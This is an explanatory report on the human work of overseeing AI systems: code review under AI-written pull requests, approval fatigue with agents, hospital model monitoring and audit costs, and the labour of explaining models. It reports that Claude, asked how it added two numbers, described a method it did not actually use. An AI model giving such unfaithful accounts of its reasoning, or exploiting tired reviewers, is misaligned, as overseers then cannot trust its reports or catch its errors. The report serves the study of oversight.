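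The study needs careful handling because Anthropic studied itself, sells the product in question and is preparing to offer shares to the public (Financial Express, *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*). Outside researchers have questioned the motives behind the study and its framing, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), a summary of a Guardian article. The claim that agents are so productive that people can't keep up is convenient for a company that sells them. The staff's complaints suit the company less well, and the waiting time comes from usage data that it could measure directly. The study is decent evidence that attention is scarce at a company that uses agents for almost everything, but it provides little evidence of how many of the agents' mistakes employees caught.

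### Code review at a company that doubled its output

Software companies keep better records of human review than most organisations. To change a shared program, a programmer submits a *pull request* showing the proposed change. A colleague usually reads it, comments if something looks wrong, and approves it. The company can then *merge* the change into the program.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses these records to follow 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year using AI tools. The company reached that goal in the tenth month, when it attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI in its own labels.

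There were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The median pull request had also grown from 35 changed lines to 61, so the amount of code to read rose faster than the number of pull requests.

| Share of pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
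| Reviewed by an automated AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |

Reviewers did some extra work that the percentages don't show. For every 100 pull requests the company had in early 2025, it had 310 by the end. The number that received a written comment from a person therefore rose from about 39 to 65, though their share fell. The number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. Most of the added human reviews were approvals without a comment. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without commenting.

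The pattern of silent approvals is what one would expect from reviewers who are running out of time, though an experienced engineer can also read a small, correct change and have nothing to add. He and colleagues also found that AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than other pull requests by the same author in the same month, after allowing for size. The AI-written pull requests drew about 9% more human comments but no more rounds of revision.

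Although review became thinner, the share of changes that engineers later reversed did not rise, and code authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. It doesn't rule out slower damage, such as code that works today but that nobody understands well enough to repair in two years. The company may also have applied its AI label more often to safer changes, and engineers reverse a bad change only if they discover the problem.

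The same evidence could also mean that much of the earlier human review wasn't catching serious faults, so the company lost little by reducing it. The study can't settle this, because the company didn't randomly assign pull requests to human or automated review. It also covers only one company, which had generous budgets for AI tools and many new code repositories. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis, so the study is more independent than Anthropic's account of its own workforce. Both sources suggest that when machines produce more, people give each item less attention unless the organisation plans for it. He and colleagues therefore recommend setting targets for how much code people review, and how closely, alongside any target for output.

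### Approval fatigue and the loss of skill

Many AI agents pause to ask for permission before running a command or changing a file. Users read the first few requests carefully, but after dozens of harmless ones they start clicking "approve" without looking, which is known as *approval fatigue*. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that this is a predictable result of how developers design agents, rather than the fault of inattentive users.

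An agent's user has to pursue her own goal while supervising the agent. To judge a single request, she may need to remember the plan, what the agent has done so far and what the next step could affect. This information is spread across long reasoning records, tool calls and generated files. People under this pressure resort to shortcuts. In one study that Mitchell and colleagues cite, experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its automated tests. Both shortcuts are usually reasonable, so people keep using them.

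Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's argument about practice. An engineer who only approves code writes less of it herself, becomes worse at noticing subtle faults and relies even more on the agent. They summarise this as "oversight degrades the overseer". They also describe a possible feedback loop. If tired users approve plans that sound confident and are easy to skim, and a developer trains an agent on those approvals, the training will favour such plans and make careful review even less likely. The mechanism is plausible, but the paper presents no measurements of the whole loop.

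Bainbridge anticipated a version of this problem that affects whole organisations. She pointed out that the people supervising automated plants in her day had learned their skills by running the plants manually, and that later generations would not have that background. At Anthropic, the share of technical hires who were junior fell from 27% to 9%, and hiring managers now put more weight on judgement and autonomy. Companies can hire experienced reviewers for some years, but Hochstein objects that an industry that stops hiring junior engineers will eventually run out of senior ones. In an earlier study of Anthropic's staff, some also reported fewer opportunities for mentoring because colleagues had started taking their questions to Claude first.

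Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent asks her to authorise an action in a plan that is already under way. That difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt. The paper argues a position and includes no experiment of its own. Much of its evidence comes from people's descriptions of their own experience or from studies of activities other than supervising agents, such as one that recorded brain activity while participants wrote essays with a language model. The case for approval fatigue is strong because it fits decades of research on alarms and attention. The case that supervising AI agents causes lasting loss of skill is weaker, and the Polish colonoscopy study is more relevant to it than the essay experiment.

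A second objection is that better tools will solve the problem, for example by giving reviewers explanations and clearer records. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but warn that an explanation can also persuade a reviewer to accept a wrong answer. Better tools also won't help a reviewer who is exhausted or whose manager rewards speed.

### Ways to reduce the load

The simplest remedy is to ask people for fewer approvals. An operator can let an agent read files and write drafts freely but require permission before it deletes data, spends money or contacts a customer. Suppose a rule like this sends the reviewer 500 of the 10,000 actions, including 35 of the 50 harmful ones. She again catches 80% of the harmful actions she sees, wrongly stops 5% of the others and spends four minutes on each action.

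| What the reviewer checks | Reviews | Harmful actions caught | Harmless actions stopped | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 10,000 | 40 | about 498 | about 667 |
| 500 actions chosen by the rule | 500 | 28 | about 23 | about 33 |
| 500 actions chosen at random | 500 | about 2 | about 25 | about 33 |

The rule saves 95% of the reviewer's time but loses 12 of the 40 catches. The loss may be smaller in practice, because 7% of the actions in her queue are now harmful instead of 0.5%, and people find common targets more easily than rare ones. She is also less likely to be exhausted. But the result depends on how many harmful actions the rule picks out. If it picks out only ten, she will catch eight and miss the other 40 harmful actions because she never sees them.

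Grouping related actions can save more time. If a reviewer needs three minutes to understand a task and one minute to check each step, ten separate approvals take 40 minutes, while a single review of all ten takes 13. Mitchell and colleagues recommend such batches when the steps form a logical unit. However, one click then approves ten actions, and the agent must be able to hold all of them until the reviewer has finished. The evidence for asking reviewers less often is mostly indirect. For example, Duke's staff cancelled 86% of the notifications from their old sepsis warning, so there was room for fewer. Mitchell and colleagues report no trial that measured how many harmful agent actions people caught before and after a cut in approval requests.

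Random sampling, in the last row of the table, prevents little harm but is a good way to measure it. It includes actions that the rule would never have escalated, so over many weeks it can reveal a kind of mistake that the rule's designers hadn't considered. An operator with 500 reviews could spend 450 on escalated actions and 50 on random ones. It would miss a few harmful actions it would otherwise have caught, but it would get a rough check on the rule, though a random sample of 50 would contain a harmful action only about 22% of the time.

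Automated first review has the most data behind it, from He and colleagues, but those data mainly show that a company can adopt it quickly. They don't include a count of the faults that the automated reviewers found or missed. Simple checks, such as whether a payment exceeds a limit, are a safe choice because software can apply them reliably without judgement. An AI reviewer is more useful for open-ended work, but it is also more likely to share the blind spots of the agent that did the work. The mammography experiment suggests that a human reviewer who sees the AI's verdict of "no problems found" before forming an opinion will often agree. Mitchell and colleagues therefore suggest having people record their own view first. This takes longer, and they acknowledge early evidence that users dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance.

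Rotation addresses tiredness and loss of practice. Bainbridge's half-hour limit implies that a person watching for rare faults should change tasks often. To keep two reviewers on duty in half-hour turns, an operator needs at least four trained people with other useful work between turns. Rotation can also mean sometimes doing the underlying task without AI, but the doctors in the Polish study kept doing some colonoscopies without the tool, and their detection rate in those examinations still fell. Perhaps they needed more unaided work, or feedback on what they had missed. Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks and rotation but cite no test of how often reviewers of AI agents should rotate.

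Seeded test cases have somewhat better experimental support. The operator plants known errors among the agent's real outputs and makes sure that none takes effect if the reviewer misses it. Airport security services similarly insert images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags. In a 2007 follow-up to their study of rare targets, Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback helped people keep finding the rare ones afterwards. This was again a laboratory search task, and a tool in a picture is much easier to define than a bad decision by an AI agent.

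Planted errors also let the operator estimate what share of harmful actions a reviewer catches. Ordinary logs can't provide this because they don't show which harmful actions she missed. If she catches 16 of 20 planted errors, her true catch rate for errors of that kind is probably between 56% and 94%. If she catches 80 of 100, the range narrows to about 71–87%. Reviewing 100 planted cases at four minutes each takes her almost seven hours.

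Planting test cases can backfire if managers use the results to punish people. Reviewers who fear a bad score will learn to recognise the planted cases, or will stop anything slightly unusual and so halt more harmless actions. Mitchell and colleagues raise a similar worry about software that tracks how fast people approve requests, which an employer could easily turn into a performance measure. They suggest that a missed test case should lead to a break, a change of task or more training. An operator can also test its own arrangements by planting the same errors in the first and last hours of a shift, or before and after it adds an automated reviewer, and comparing how many its staff catch.

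## How many hours and how much money the work takes

A reviewer's four minutes per case are easy to count because they recur all day and can be timed. The organisation also pays for work that happens only once, rarely, or in another department. Five kinds of work are worth separating because the amount of each depends on different factors and they fall to different people.

| Kind of work | Examples | Grows with | Who usually bears it |
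|---|---|---|---|
| Set-up | Connecting data feeds, testing on local cases, training staff | Number of systems and sites | The operator's data and IT staff, and the developer, who recovers it in the price |
| Recurring work per system | Routine checks, updating documents, managing licences | Number of systems | The operator's data staff and the developer's support staff |
| Work per case | Checking a score, correcting a draft | Number of cases | Decision-makers, often within their existing hours |
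| Work per incident | Finding a fault, repairing it, reopening decisions | Number of faults | Engineers, and staff who do the task by hand meanwhile |
| Withdrawal | Exporting data, retraining staff, restoring an older routine | How much staff depend on the system | The operator |

Let S be the hours of set-up, W the hours of withdrawal and L the years in use. Let R be the recurring hours per year, N the cases per year at c hours each, and M the incidents per year at i hours each. Then:

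hours per year = (S + W) / L + R + cN + iM

Suppose the lender spends 600 hours setting up its credit model and 200 withdrawing it after five years. Each year, routine checks take 150 hours and six incidents take 30 hours each. Loan officers spend ten minutes on each of the 400 applications that reach them every week. With setup and withdrawal spread over the five years, the total is about 3,960 hours a year, and the loan officers account for 88% of it. An estimate of monitoring time alone would include only the 150 hours of routine checks.

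Without the model, though, the loan officers would have to read all 2,000 weekly applications, which would take about 17,300 hours a year. The lender could count their remaining 3,470 hours as time spent on human oversight, or as the part of an old job that the model didn't replace. Compliance costs raise the same problem, because the law adds only the cost of work that the company wouldn't have done anyway. Under the EU AI Act, technical documentation is mostly set-up work, keeping it current is recurring work, and reporting serious incidents takes work each time one occurs.

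### Hidden labour in hospitals

Saving or adding hours of work doesn't always change what an employer spends. Wang and Wang (2026), in *Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment*, distinguish observed work, the value of that labour, and the cash a hospital pays or saves. If a tool saves each of 30 nurses ten minutes a shift, the hospital gains five hours of labour and can put a price on them, but its wage bill stays the same unless it cuts overtime or staffing. Extra checking can also be missing from the accounts if nurses do it during their breaks.

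The review covers *operational AI*, meaning tools for documentation, scheduling, coordination and similar tasks. Wang and Wang grouped 15 reports into 12 clusters, each about one deployment or programme. To qualify, a report had to describe real use in a hospital or health system, some activity or responsibility after deployment, and an identifiable person or group who bore it. Because every cluster had to include such work, the review can't show how common or heavy the work is across hospitals. Wang and Wang acknowledge this and conclude that the evidence is stronger for the work's existence and distribution than for its monetary cost.

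Ten of the 12 clusters contain only observed work. For example, Guo and colleagues counted 1,804 word-level edits that clinicians at a California health system made to 200 AI-drafted notes, or about nine per note. They didn't time the edits, and a doctor might correct one word in two seconds but spend five minutes checking the record for the patient's medications before correcting another.

The fullest figures come from three hospitals in Taiwan, where a language model drafts handover notes and nurses check them. Chen and colleagues estimated that the model saved 474 to 981 hours a month and cost $1,871 to $2,464 a month to operate. Depending on how those ranges pair up, the hospitals paid about $2 to $5 for each hour saved. Chen and colleagues did not count the value of the time as a budget saving.

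Using a language model need not mean more checking. Heilmeyer, Lyssenko and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation outcomes of AI documentation support in routine clinical practice*, followed 27 junior eye doctors at a German hospital for a year. A language model suggested how to continue the last section of a discharge letter, up to a sentence or two at a time. Senior doctors already had to approve every letter and could send it back. Extra rounds of review fell from 36 to 26 per 100 letters among the 11 doctors who kept using the tool, and from 27 to 23 among the other 16. The difference between the groups' trends was not statistically significant.

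The study found no sign that the tool created more work for the senior doctors. It can't rule out a modest increase, because the groups were small and doctors chose whether to use the tool. It also counted rounds of review, not minutes, and senior doctors may read a letter more slowly if they suspect that software wrote part of it. The tool's design probably helped, because its users could reject errors before a letter reached anyone else. On average they accepted only 31% of the suggestions.

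Monitoring can also prevent enough damage to justify the work. At UW Health in Wisconsin, a change to a note template was associated with a fall in the accuracy of diagnosis coding from 79% to 35%. Staff noticed because they were monitoring the tool, and they redesigned the template and retrained users. A full account of monitoring should include both the hours they spent and the damage that months of badly coded notes would have done if nobody had noticed.

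Evidence is most limited on the work of withdrawing a system. A government hospital in Southeast Asia launched an information chatbot in December 2023 and discontinued it in February 2025, after low use and overlap with other systems prompted a cost-benefit review. Staff in each department had uploaded and updated its content on top of their normal jobs. Yeow and colleagues studied the case but did not give a cost for withdrawing the chatbot. Packer and colleagues surveyed NHS staff after the removal of a tool for reading chest X-rays and found that the removal created logistical work, but only 21.4% of those surveyed responded.

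### The Stanford audit

A 2025 KFF Health News article, republished by Scientific American, covers the cost of keeping hospital AI working. Its only firm measurement is that Stanford needed 115 hours over eight to ten months to audit two models. Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, asked whether AI would be viable if it raised the cost of care by a hypothetical 20%. Robert Califf, then head of the FDA, said he didn't believe a single US health system could validate an AI algorithm in clinical use.

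The 115 hours reported in the press is an average from *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models* (Lu, Sattler and colleagues, 2022). The team audited the models in three settings, which took 145 hours in primary care, 88 in inpatient cancer care and 111 in general hospital medicine, or 344 hours in total. The paper's abstract also gives 115 hours without labelling it an average, so it was natural for the reporter to read it as the total.

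Both models estimate a patient's risk of dying within a year, to help clinicians decide which patients to talk to about their wishes for care. Waiting to see who died would have delayed the audit, so the team asked clinicians whether they would be surprised if a given patient died within one year (two years in primary care) and compared their answers with the models' outputs. The primary care audit, which covered one of the models, shows how the time was spent.

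| Task in the primary care audit | Hours |
|---|---|
| Processing and analysing the data | 41 |
| Arranging chocolates as an incentive for clinicians | 26 |
| Calculating how many patients the audit needed | 25 |
| Asking clinicians for their judgements | 25 |
| Clinicians' answers, and recording them | 9 |
| Ethics approval for linking patients to their clinicians | 9 |
| Surveying the people who would decide on the model | 8 |
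| Retrieving predictions and presenting the results | 2 |

The clinicians spent about six hours answering, and it took about 50 hours to get them to answer. That effort brought in 89% of the requested answers, but a budget based on the minutes an expert needs to judge each case would have left out most of the labour.

The audit found problems that an average would have hidden. Among Hispanic or Latino men in inpatient cancer care whose records listed their race as "Other", there were 13 cases in which clinicians would not have been surprised if the patient died within the year. One of the models, made by Epic, flagged none of them. Thirteen cases are too few for a precise estimate but enough to justify a closer look. The 344 hours do not include time for that closer look or for any repair.

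Lu and colleagues classed about a third of the time as iteration, such as rewriting code, and thought they could repeat the audit in 75 hours per setting. All the hours are the team's own estimates. Stanford also had advantages, including patient records already in a standard format, and a hospital without these would have to build them first.

### Routine checks at the Mayo Clinic

Routine monitoring can take little time. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* (Faust, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) describes a Mayo Clinic model that identifies inpatients who may need palliative care. Four staff members take month-long turns checking its monitoring screens every Monday and Thursday. Each check takes five to ten minutes if nothing is wrong, or nine to 17 hours a year.

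Building those screens took six months of calendar time. The team had also planned to track whether flagged patients went on to receive palliative care, but that required a separate data pipeline and other projects took priority. The annual figure is low partly because the team left out this tracking, which would have shown whether the model was still accurate.

Incidents take additional time. Faust and colleagues list 14 between August 2019 and May 2023, but they compiled the list from old emails, so it is probably incomplete. Most were infrastructure faults, such as an expired certificate or a database that was slow to refresh. IT staff normally fixed these the same day, but when the hospital furloughed some of them during the pandemic, repairs took up to a week. One incident needed a data scientist. Blood tests for troponin, a marker of heart damage, seemed to be declining, and the team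 found that the hospital had adopted a new laboratory code that the model didn't recognise. Faust and colleagues don't report how long this investigation took, but it may well have taken more time than a year of uneventful Monday checks.

### How many hospitals do this work

*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) uses responses from 2,174 hospitals to a 2024 survey. Among those that used predictive models, 66% had evaluated most or all of them for accuracy on their own data, 53% had evaluated them for bias, and 53% monitored them after deployment. About 47% did all three, and 33% did none for most of their models.

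These figures are hard to reconcile with Califf's remark unless "evaluate" covers very different amounts of effort, which it probably does. In *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* (Owens, Griffen and Damaraju, 2025), an informatician at a large academic health system says that staff there put a tool into use and look at its performance "at some time point down the road". A hospital that did this could truthfully give the same survey answer as one that ran a 344-hour audit. About half of eligible hospitals responded to the survey, with one person answering for each, and those with something to report may have been more likely to respond.

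Hospitals with more resources seem to evaluate their models more often, though the evidence is indirect. Everson and colleagues cite 2023 data showing that independent hospitals evaluated their models less often than hospitals in larger systems. Their own breakdown by hospital size covers the use of generative AI (27% of small hospitals and 42% of large ones), not its evaluation. Of the hospitals with none of the three evaluation practices, 28% were already using generative AI in their patient records.

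### A projected budget for a cancer model

Hospitals rarely publish a full budget for a model, but Keller, Schuessler and colleagues (2025) projected one in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Preventing Acute Care Use in Oncology Patients*. Their model would predict which patients starting cancer treatment will need an emergency visit or unplanned hospital stay. They assumed $1 million for deployment in the first year, $200,000 a year for upkeep after that, and $112,765 a year for staff to follow up the alerts. Over six years, the total is about $2.7 million, or $205 for each of the 13,062 patients.

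The staff would be a quarter-time nurse and a half-time advanced practice provider, such as a nurse practitioner. At the accuracy Keller and colleagues report, the model would flag about 1,210 of the 2,177 patients each year, and about 870 of those flags would be false alarms. At ten minutes per flag, the nurse would need roughly 200 hours a year, well within a quarter-time post. This estimate assumes that the model flags each patient only once, and the post would be too small if the model repeated its alerts weekly.

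The projected benefits need more caution than the costs. Keller and colleagues put the savings at $31 million over six years, but their inputs give about $9.5 million. Preventing 119 episodes a year at $17,032 each would save $12.2 million over the six years, before subtracting the $2.7 million cost. The $31 million appears to be the sum of six year-end running totals, which would count the first year's saving six times. Even $9.5 million is too high, because $17,032 is the whole cost of care for a patient who has an episode, and a patient without one still costs $9,591. Counting only the difference gives a net saving of about $2.6 million, with a loss in the first year.

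The analysis also takes the viewpoint of Medicare, the US public insurer for older people. Medicare would pay for fewer emergency visits, while the hospital would employ the nurse and maintain the software, so a project like this can save money overall and still be a bad deal for the organisation that staffs it.

### McKinsey's 70–75%

A widely repeated figure for the cost of human oversight of AI agents comes from McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off*, a guide for business leaders. The guide says that for an agent doing a customer service task in banking, running the language model is "frequently" 20–25% of the variable running costs, and human oversight 70–75%. McKinsey doesn't publish the number of cases, the wages or the method behind the split, so the figure is best read as a consultancy's estimate for one kind of task.

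*Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, an opinion piece in The Business Times by an employee of the database company MongoDB, repeats the number but omits "frequently" and says McKinsey "found" the share. It does keep the word "variable" and warn that other workflows would differ.

Variable costs exclude infrastructure and the data scientists who maintain and improve the agent, which McKinsey counts as fixed costs. Another example in the guide allows a rough estimate of oversight's share of the total cost. An agent that helps 2,500 new customers a year open accounts costs $10,000 to $15,000, and doubling the number of customers raises the cost to $15,000 to $20,000. The extra 2,500 customers therefore add about $5,000, or $2 each. If the same split of variable costs applies to this agent, oversight makes up about 23–38% of the total cost at the lower volume and 35–50% at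 the higher one. The share grows because the number of reviews rises with the number of customers while fixed costs stay the same.

McKinsey expects risk and other experts to review 10–20% of onboarding runs. At about $1.45 of oversight per customer, that works out to about $7 to $15 per review, or seven to 15 minutes of work at $60 an hour. That is a plausible amount of time for a routine file but very little for a suspected fraud.

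A large human share of the cost doesn't necessarily mean a lot of oversight. If people account for $75 of every $100 spent and the language model for $25, halving the model's price raises the human share to 86%, even though people work the same hours. An operator deciding how many reviewers to hire needs to know how many hours each case takes, which can't be worked out from the cost share alone.

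### Why the figures disagree

These sources measure different parts of the work, so none of them is a good estimate of the total. The Mayo Clinic's nine to 17 hours cover routine checks on one model, Stanford's 344 hours cover a one-off audit, and McKinsey's percentage covers the people who review an agent's cases but not those who maintain the agent.

Financial records also omit much of the work. A doctor who corrects an AI-drafted note at nine in the evening adds nothing to the payroll, and an engineer who repairs a data feed for 12 systems will probably charge her time to general IT. Elapsed time, by contrast, can overstate the work. Stanford's eight to ten months included long waits for replies, and nobody was reviewing during the 80% of session time that Anthropic's agents spent waiting for a person.

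Published evaluations often leave out these costs. Wang and Wang cite a review by Godoy Junior and colleagues of 117 economic evaluations of medical AI, in which 28% reported implementation costs and 57% reported operating costs. *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, a scoping review, warns that cost-effectiveness models often omit continuous retraining and monitoring, so reported returns can be too high. The cost of not monitoring is even harder to estimate. For example, no hospital's accounts include a figure for the conversations that Penn's mortality model failed to prompt.

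An operator can get better numbers than these by collecting its own. For one month, staff could record their time under the five headings, including unpaid time, and note what they would have been doing without the system. A month is too short to record many incidents, so those need a separate log kept all year.

### Whether one team can look after many models

Some of the work has to be done only once. Faust and colleagues wrote their monitoring software in modules so that it could also monitor other Mayo Clinic models, and Lu and colleagues expected a repeat audit to take a third less time. Other work must be repeated for each model, because each needs its own labels, its own thresholds and somebody who understands what its outputs are for.

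Suppose a shared monitoring platform takes 1,000 hours to build and lasts five years, so building it averages 200 hours a year. Each model also needs 13 hours of routine checks, a 75-hour annual audit and 40 hours for incidents.

| Models on the platform | Hours per model per year | Total hours per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 328 | 328 |
| 10 | 148 | 1,480 |
| 50 | 132 | 6,600 |

The hours needed per model fall from 328 to 148 over the first few models, then barely fall further. Fifty models still need about four full-time people, so a manager who expected the early drop to continue would leave the team badly short of staff.

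Averages also obscure days when the workload is unusually heavy. Mayo's log includes model errors after an upgrade to the electronic health record. If 50 models rely on the same record, one upgrade can break many of them at once. A single repair may fix them all, but until then the team has to work out which scores clinicians should ignore.

No source here measures how the cost per model changes as a team takes on more models. Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026), in *State of the AI*, report that one Mayo Clinic radiology team has released 17 algorithms since 2019 and has only recently put more effort into monitoring them. Releasing models evidently scales well, but it is less clear whether looking after them does. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* notes that current methods are often tailored to one workflow, which makes them hard to extend.

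Small hospitals have too few models to spread the cost of a platform, so several proposals would let them share one. FAMOS describes such a service, tested so far only in simulation. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, an interview study, suggests that regional networks could support hospitals with fewer resources. Sharing should reduce duplicated set-up and routine checks, but Wang and Wang caution that it also moves work to a regional body whose capacity researchers rarely measure. Some work also has to stay at the hospital. When the shared service reports that a model has started missing patients, someone there has to find those patients and decide what to do until the model is fixed.

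## Explaining a model compared with running it

The Stanford team spent 344 hours measuring how reliable and fair two models were. Explaining why a model gave a particular score is a separate job that needs different skills and is usually done at another time. An operator may hope that explanations will save as many hours as they take, by making checks and investigations quicker. Whether they do depends on how much human work an explanation takes and whether it helps anyone notice a wrong output.

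### Dividing the credit for a score

For models that score cases, the most common explanation is a feature attribution, and the most common method for producing one comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide the winnings of a team game among players whose contributions depend on one another. To explain a model, software treats its inputs as the players and its output as the winnings.

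Let n be the number of inputs, and let v(S) be the model's output when it has only the inputs in a set S. The *Shapley value* of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out input i, and |S| is the number of inputs in the set. The first bracket is a weight, equal to the share of all possible orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. The second bracket is the change in the output when i is added to S. The Shapley value of i is therefore the average change in the output from adding i, taken over all possible orders of the inputs.

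Suppose a credit model has two inputs, a recent missed payment (A) and a large existing debt (B). The model returns a risk of 0.1 with neither input, 0.3 with A alone, 0.2 with B alone and 0.5 with both. The inputs can be added in only two orders, A then B or B then A, so each input's contribution is averaged over those two.

| Order | Change when A arrives | Change when B arrives |
|---|---|---|
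| A, then B | 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 | 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 |
| B, then A | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 | 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.15 |

The two values add up to 0.4, the difference between 0.5 and 0.1. On its own, A adds 0.2 and B adds 0.1. The remaining 0.1 appears only when the applicant has both problems, and the method splits it equally between A and B.

Each extra input doubles the number of sets. Ten inputs make 1,024 sets and 20 make about a million. With 60 inputs, a computer that ran the model a million times a second would need about 36,500 years to explain one score. Software therefore estimates the values, for example by adding the inputs one at a time in a random order and averaging the changes in the score over many such orders.

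### What people still have to do

The formula requires the model's output without an applicant's income, but most models need a number in every field. The software has to fill the gap with other people's incomes, and somebody has to choose whose. Suppose the lender's model adds one percentage point of risk for every £200 less that a person earns each month, and an applicant earns £2,400. Her income adds three points compared with the average applicant, who earns £3,000, and five compared with the average approved applicant, who earns £3,400. Compared with the average refused applicant, who earns £2,200, it subtracts one point. All three answers describe the model correctly, so the choice depends on what the reader wants to know.

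Someone also has to check that the answer is stable. If an input's effect varies between orders with a standard deviation of 0.05, the average over 100 random orders has a standard error of 0.005. Two inputs with true values of 0.031 and 0.027 could easily swap places the next time the software runs. Reducing the error to 0.001 takes 2,500 orders. Instability is a practical problem. A company that explains credit models for financial institutions told Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues that LIME, a rival method, often gave reasons that did not fit human intuition (*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, 2020). Other researchers have traced LIME's fragility partly to random sampling.

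Intuition is a risky test of an explanation, though. Bhatt and colleagues found that organisations generally treat the judgement of subject experts as the standard for a good explanation, but an expert who rejects an odd explanation may be rejecting an accurate description of an odd model. At a company that analysed video of drivers' faces, one explanation was useful because it was surprising. It showed that a model trained to detect raised cheeks was looking at the mouth, because people raise their cheeks when they smile.

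The last step is to translate the output for the customer. The credit company could say that "55% of the decision was decided by your age", but that doesn't help a customer decide what to do next. A *counterfactual explanation* is easier to use. The software looks for the smallest change to an application that would reverse the decision. For example, it might find that the lender would have approved the loan if the applicant had earned $5,000 more. People still have to define "smallest" and rule out impossible changes, such as becoming ten years younger. A company working on Medicare applications built a screen where experts could set those limits.

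Some explanations are hard to use on large datasets. Engineers at the driver-video company could look at the highlighted areas in one video and judge whether the model was attending to the right part of the face. They could not do this for 100 million frames, and averaging the highlights was meaningless because faces move. The company considered having software sort the frames into groups, but people would still have had to label the groups. Bhatt and colleagues describe work like this in some detail but do not report how many hours it takes.

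### Tracing a language model's answer

Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside models, report how many hours their work takes. Software can highlight the words in a prompt that most influenced a language model's answer, but the highlights don't show the steps the model took from those words to the answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tried to trace those steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by their employer, Anthropic.

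Researchers first built a stand-in for part of the model from 30 million components that often correspond to ideas a person can recognise. For each prompt, software then draws an *attribution graph*, a diagram of which components influenced which others, and removes the weakest links. The researchers read passages that activate each component, name it, and group related components by hand. To check the result, they suppress or strengthen a group inside the original model and see whether the answer changes as expected from the graph. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found one group for Dallas, another for Texas and another that promoted the answer "Austin". Replacing the Texas group with one for California made the model answer "Sacramento".

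Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that understanding the results for a prompt of only tens of words took "a few hours of human effort". *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) puts the manual work at one to two researcher-hours per graph. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2025) puts it at about two hours per prompt for an experienced person. The last two papers took their figures from earlier work and included no timings of their own.

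Many of those hours produce nothing useful. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small fraction of what the model did. If failures take as long as successes, each useful explanation requires four to eight hours of work. Spending even one hour on each answer from the chatbot that gives 10,000 a day would require 1,250 people working eight-hour days.

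Patel and colleagues gave the naming and grouping to another language model. This cost three to six cents for a graph with about 80 components and 61 cents for one with about 585. They tested it on 100 questions like the one about Dallas, and in 97 of them it found a group for the intermediate step, such as Texas. In a comparison on 15 graphs, its groups did about as well as human ones, although the judge was also a language model.

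They then used the method as a filter. Software grouped the components for 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, and a language model chose ten of the resulting graphs for people to read. Two of the ten proved interesting. Grouping the components by hand would have taken 1,000 to 2,000 hours. Using software cost about five cents a graph, or roughly $50 in total.

The saving applies to one step, since people still had to choose the questions, write the instructions and judge the final ten graphs. Patel and colleagues did not measure how long that work took. The groups were also too coarse to show how the model did arithmetic. Both papers studied Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, so the costs and results may be quite different for the models most operators rent.

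Birardi and Paulo tested groups of components by changing them and checking how the model's answers changed. They tried to make the model answer "Austin" to questions about cities in the other 49 states. This worked for 40 states with the automated groups for Dallas, Texas and Austin, for 38 with the human groups, and for none with randomly chosen components. Only the Dallas graph had human labels, so the test of the human groups also used automated groups for the other 49 states. The method redirected the answer in 73% of swaps between US states, the subject on which Birardi and Paulo had developed it. On three new subjects, the rate was 78% for books, 42% for products and 19% for paintings.

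Most operators can't trace a model's computation themselves, because tracing requires access to the model's internal values, which a customer who sends prompts to a vendor's model doesn't have. Asking the model to explain itself takes seconds, but the explanation may not match what the model computed. Anthropic found that when Claude added 36 and 59, one internal path estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the method taught in school, carrying the one. A support team that pastes such an explanation into an incident report would be recording a plausible story with no evidence that it is true.

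### Who uses explanations

Bhatt and colleagues interviewed about 50 people at roughly 30 organisations. About 20 were data scientists who did not yet use explanation tools, and the other 30 or so described how their organisations used them. Machine learning engineers used the tools most often, mainly to find faults in a model before its release. Experts such as loan officers and content moderators were the next most frequent users. Customers and others affected by a model's decisions hardly ever saw an explanation.

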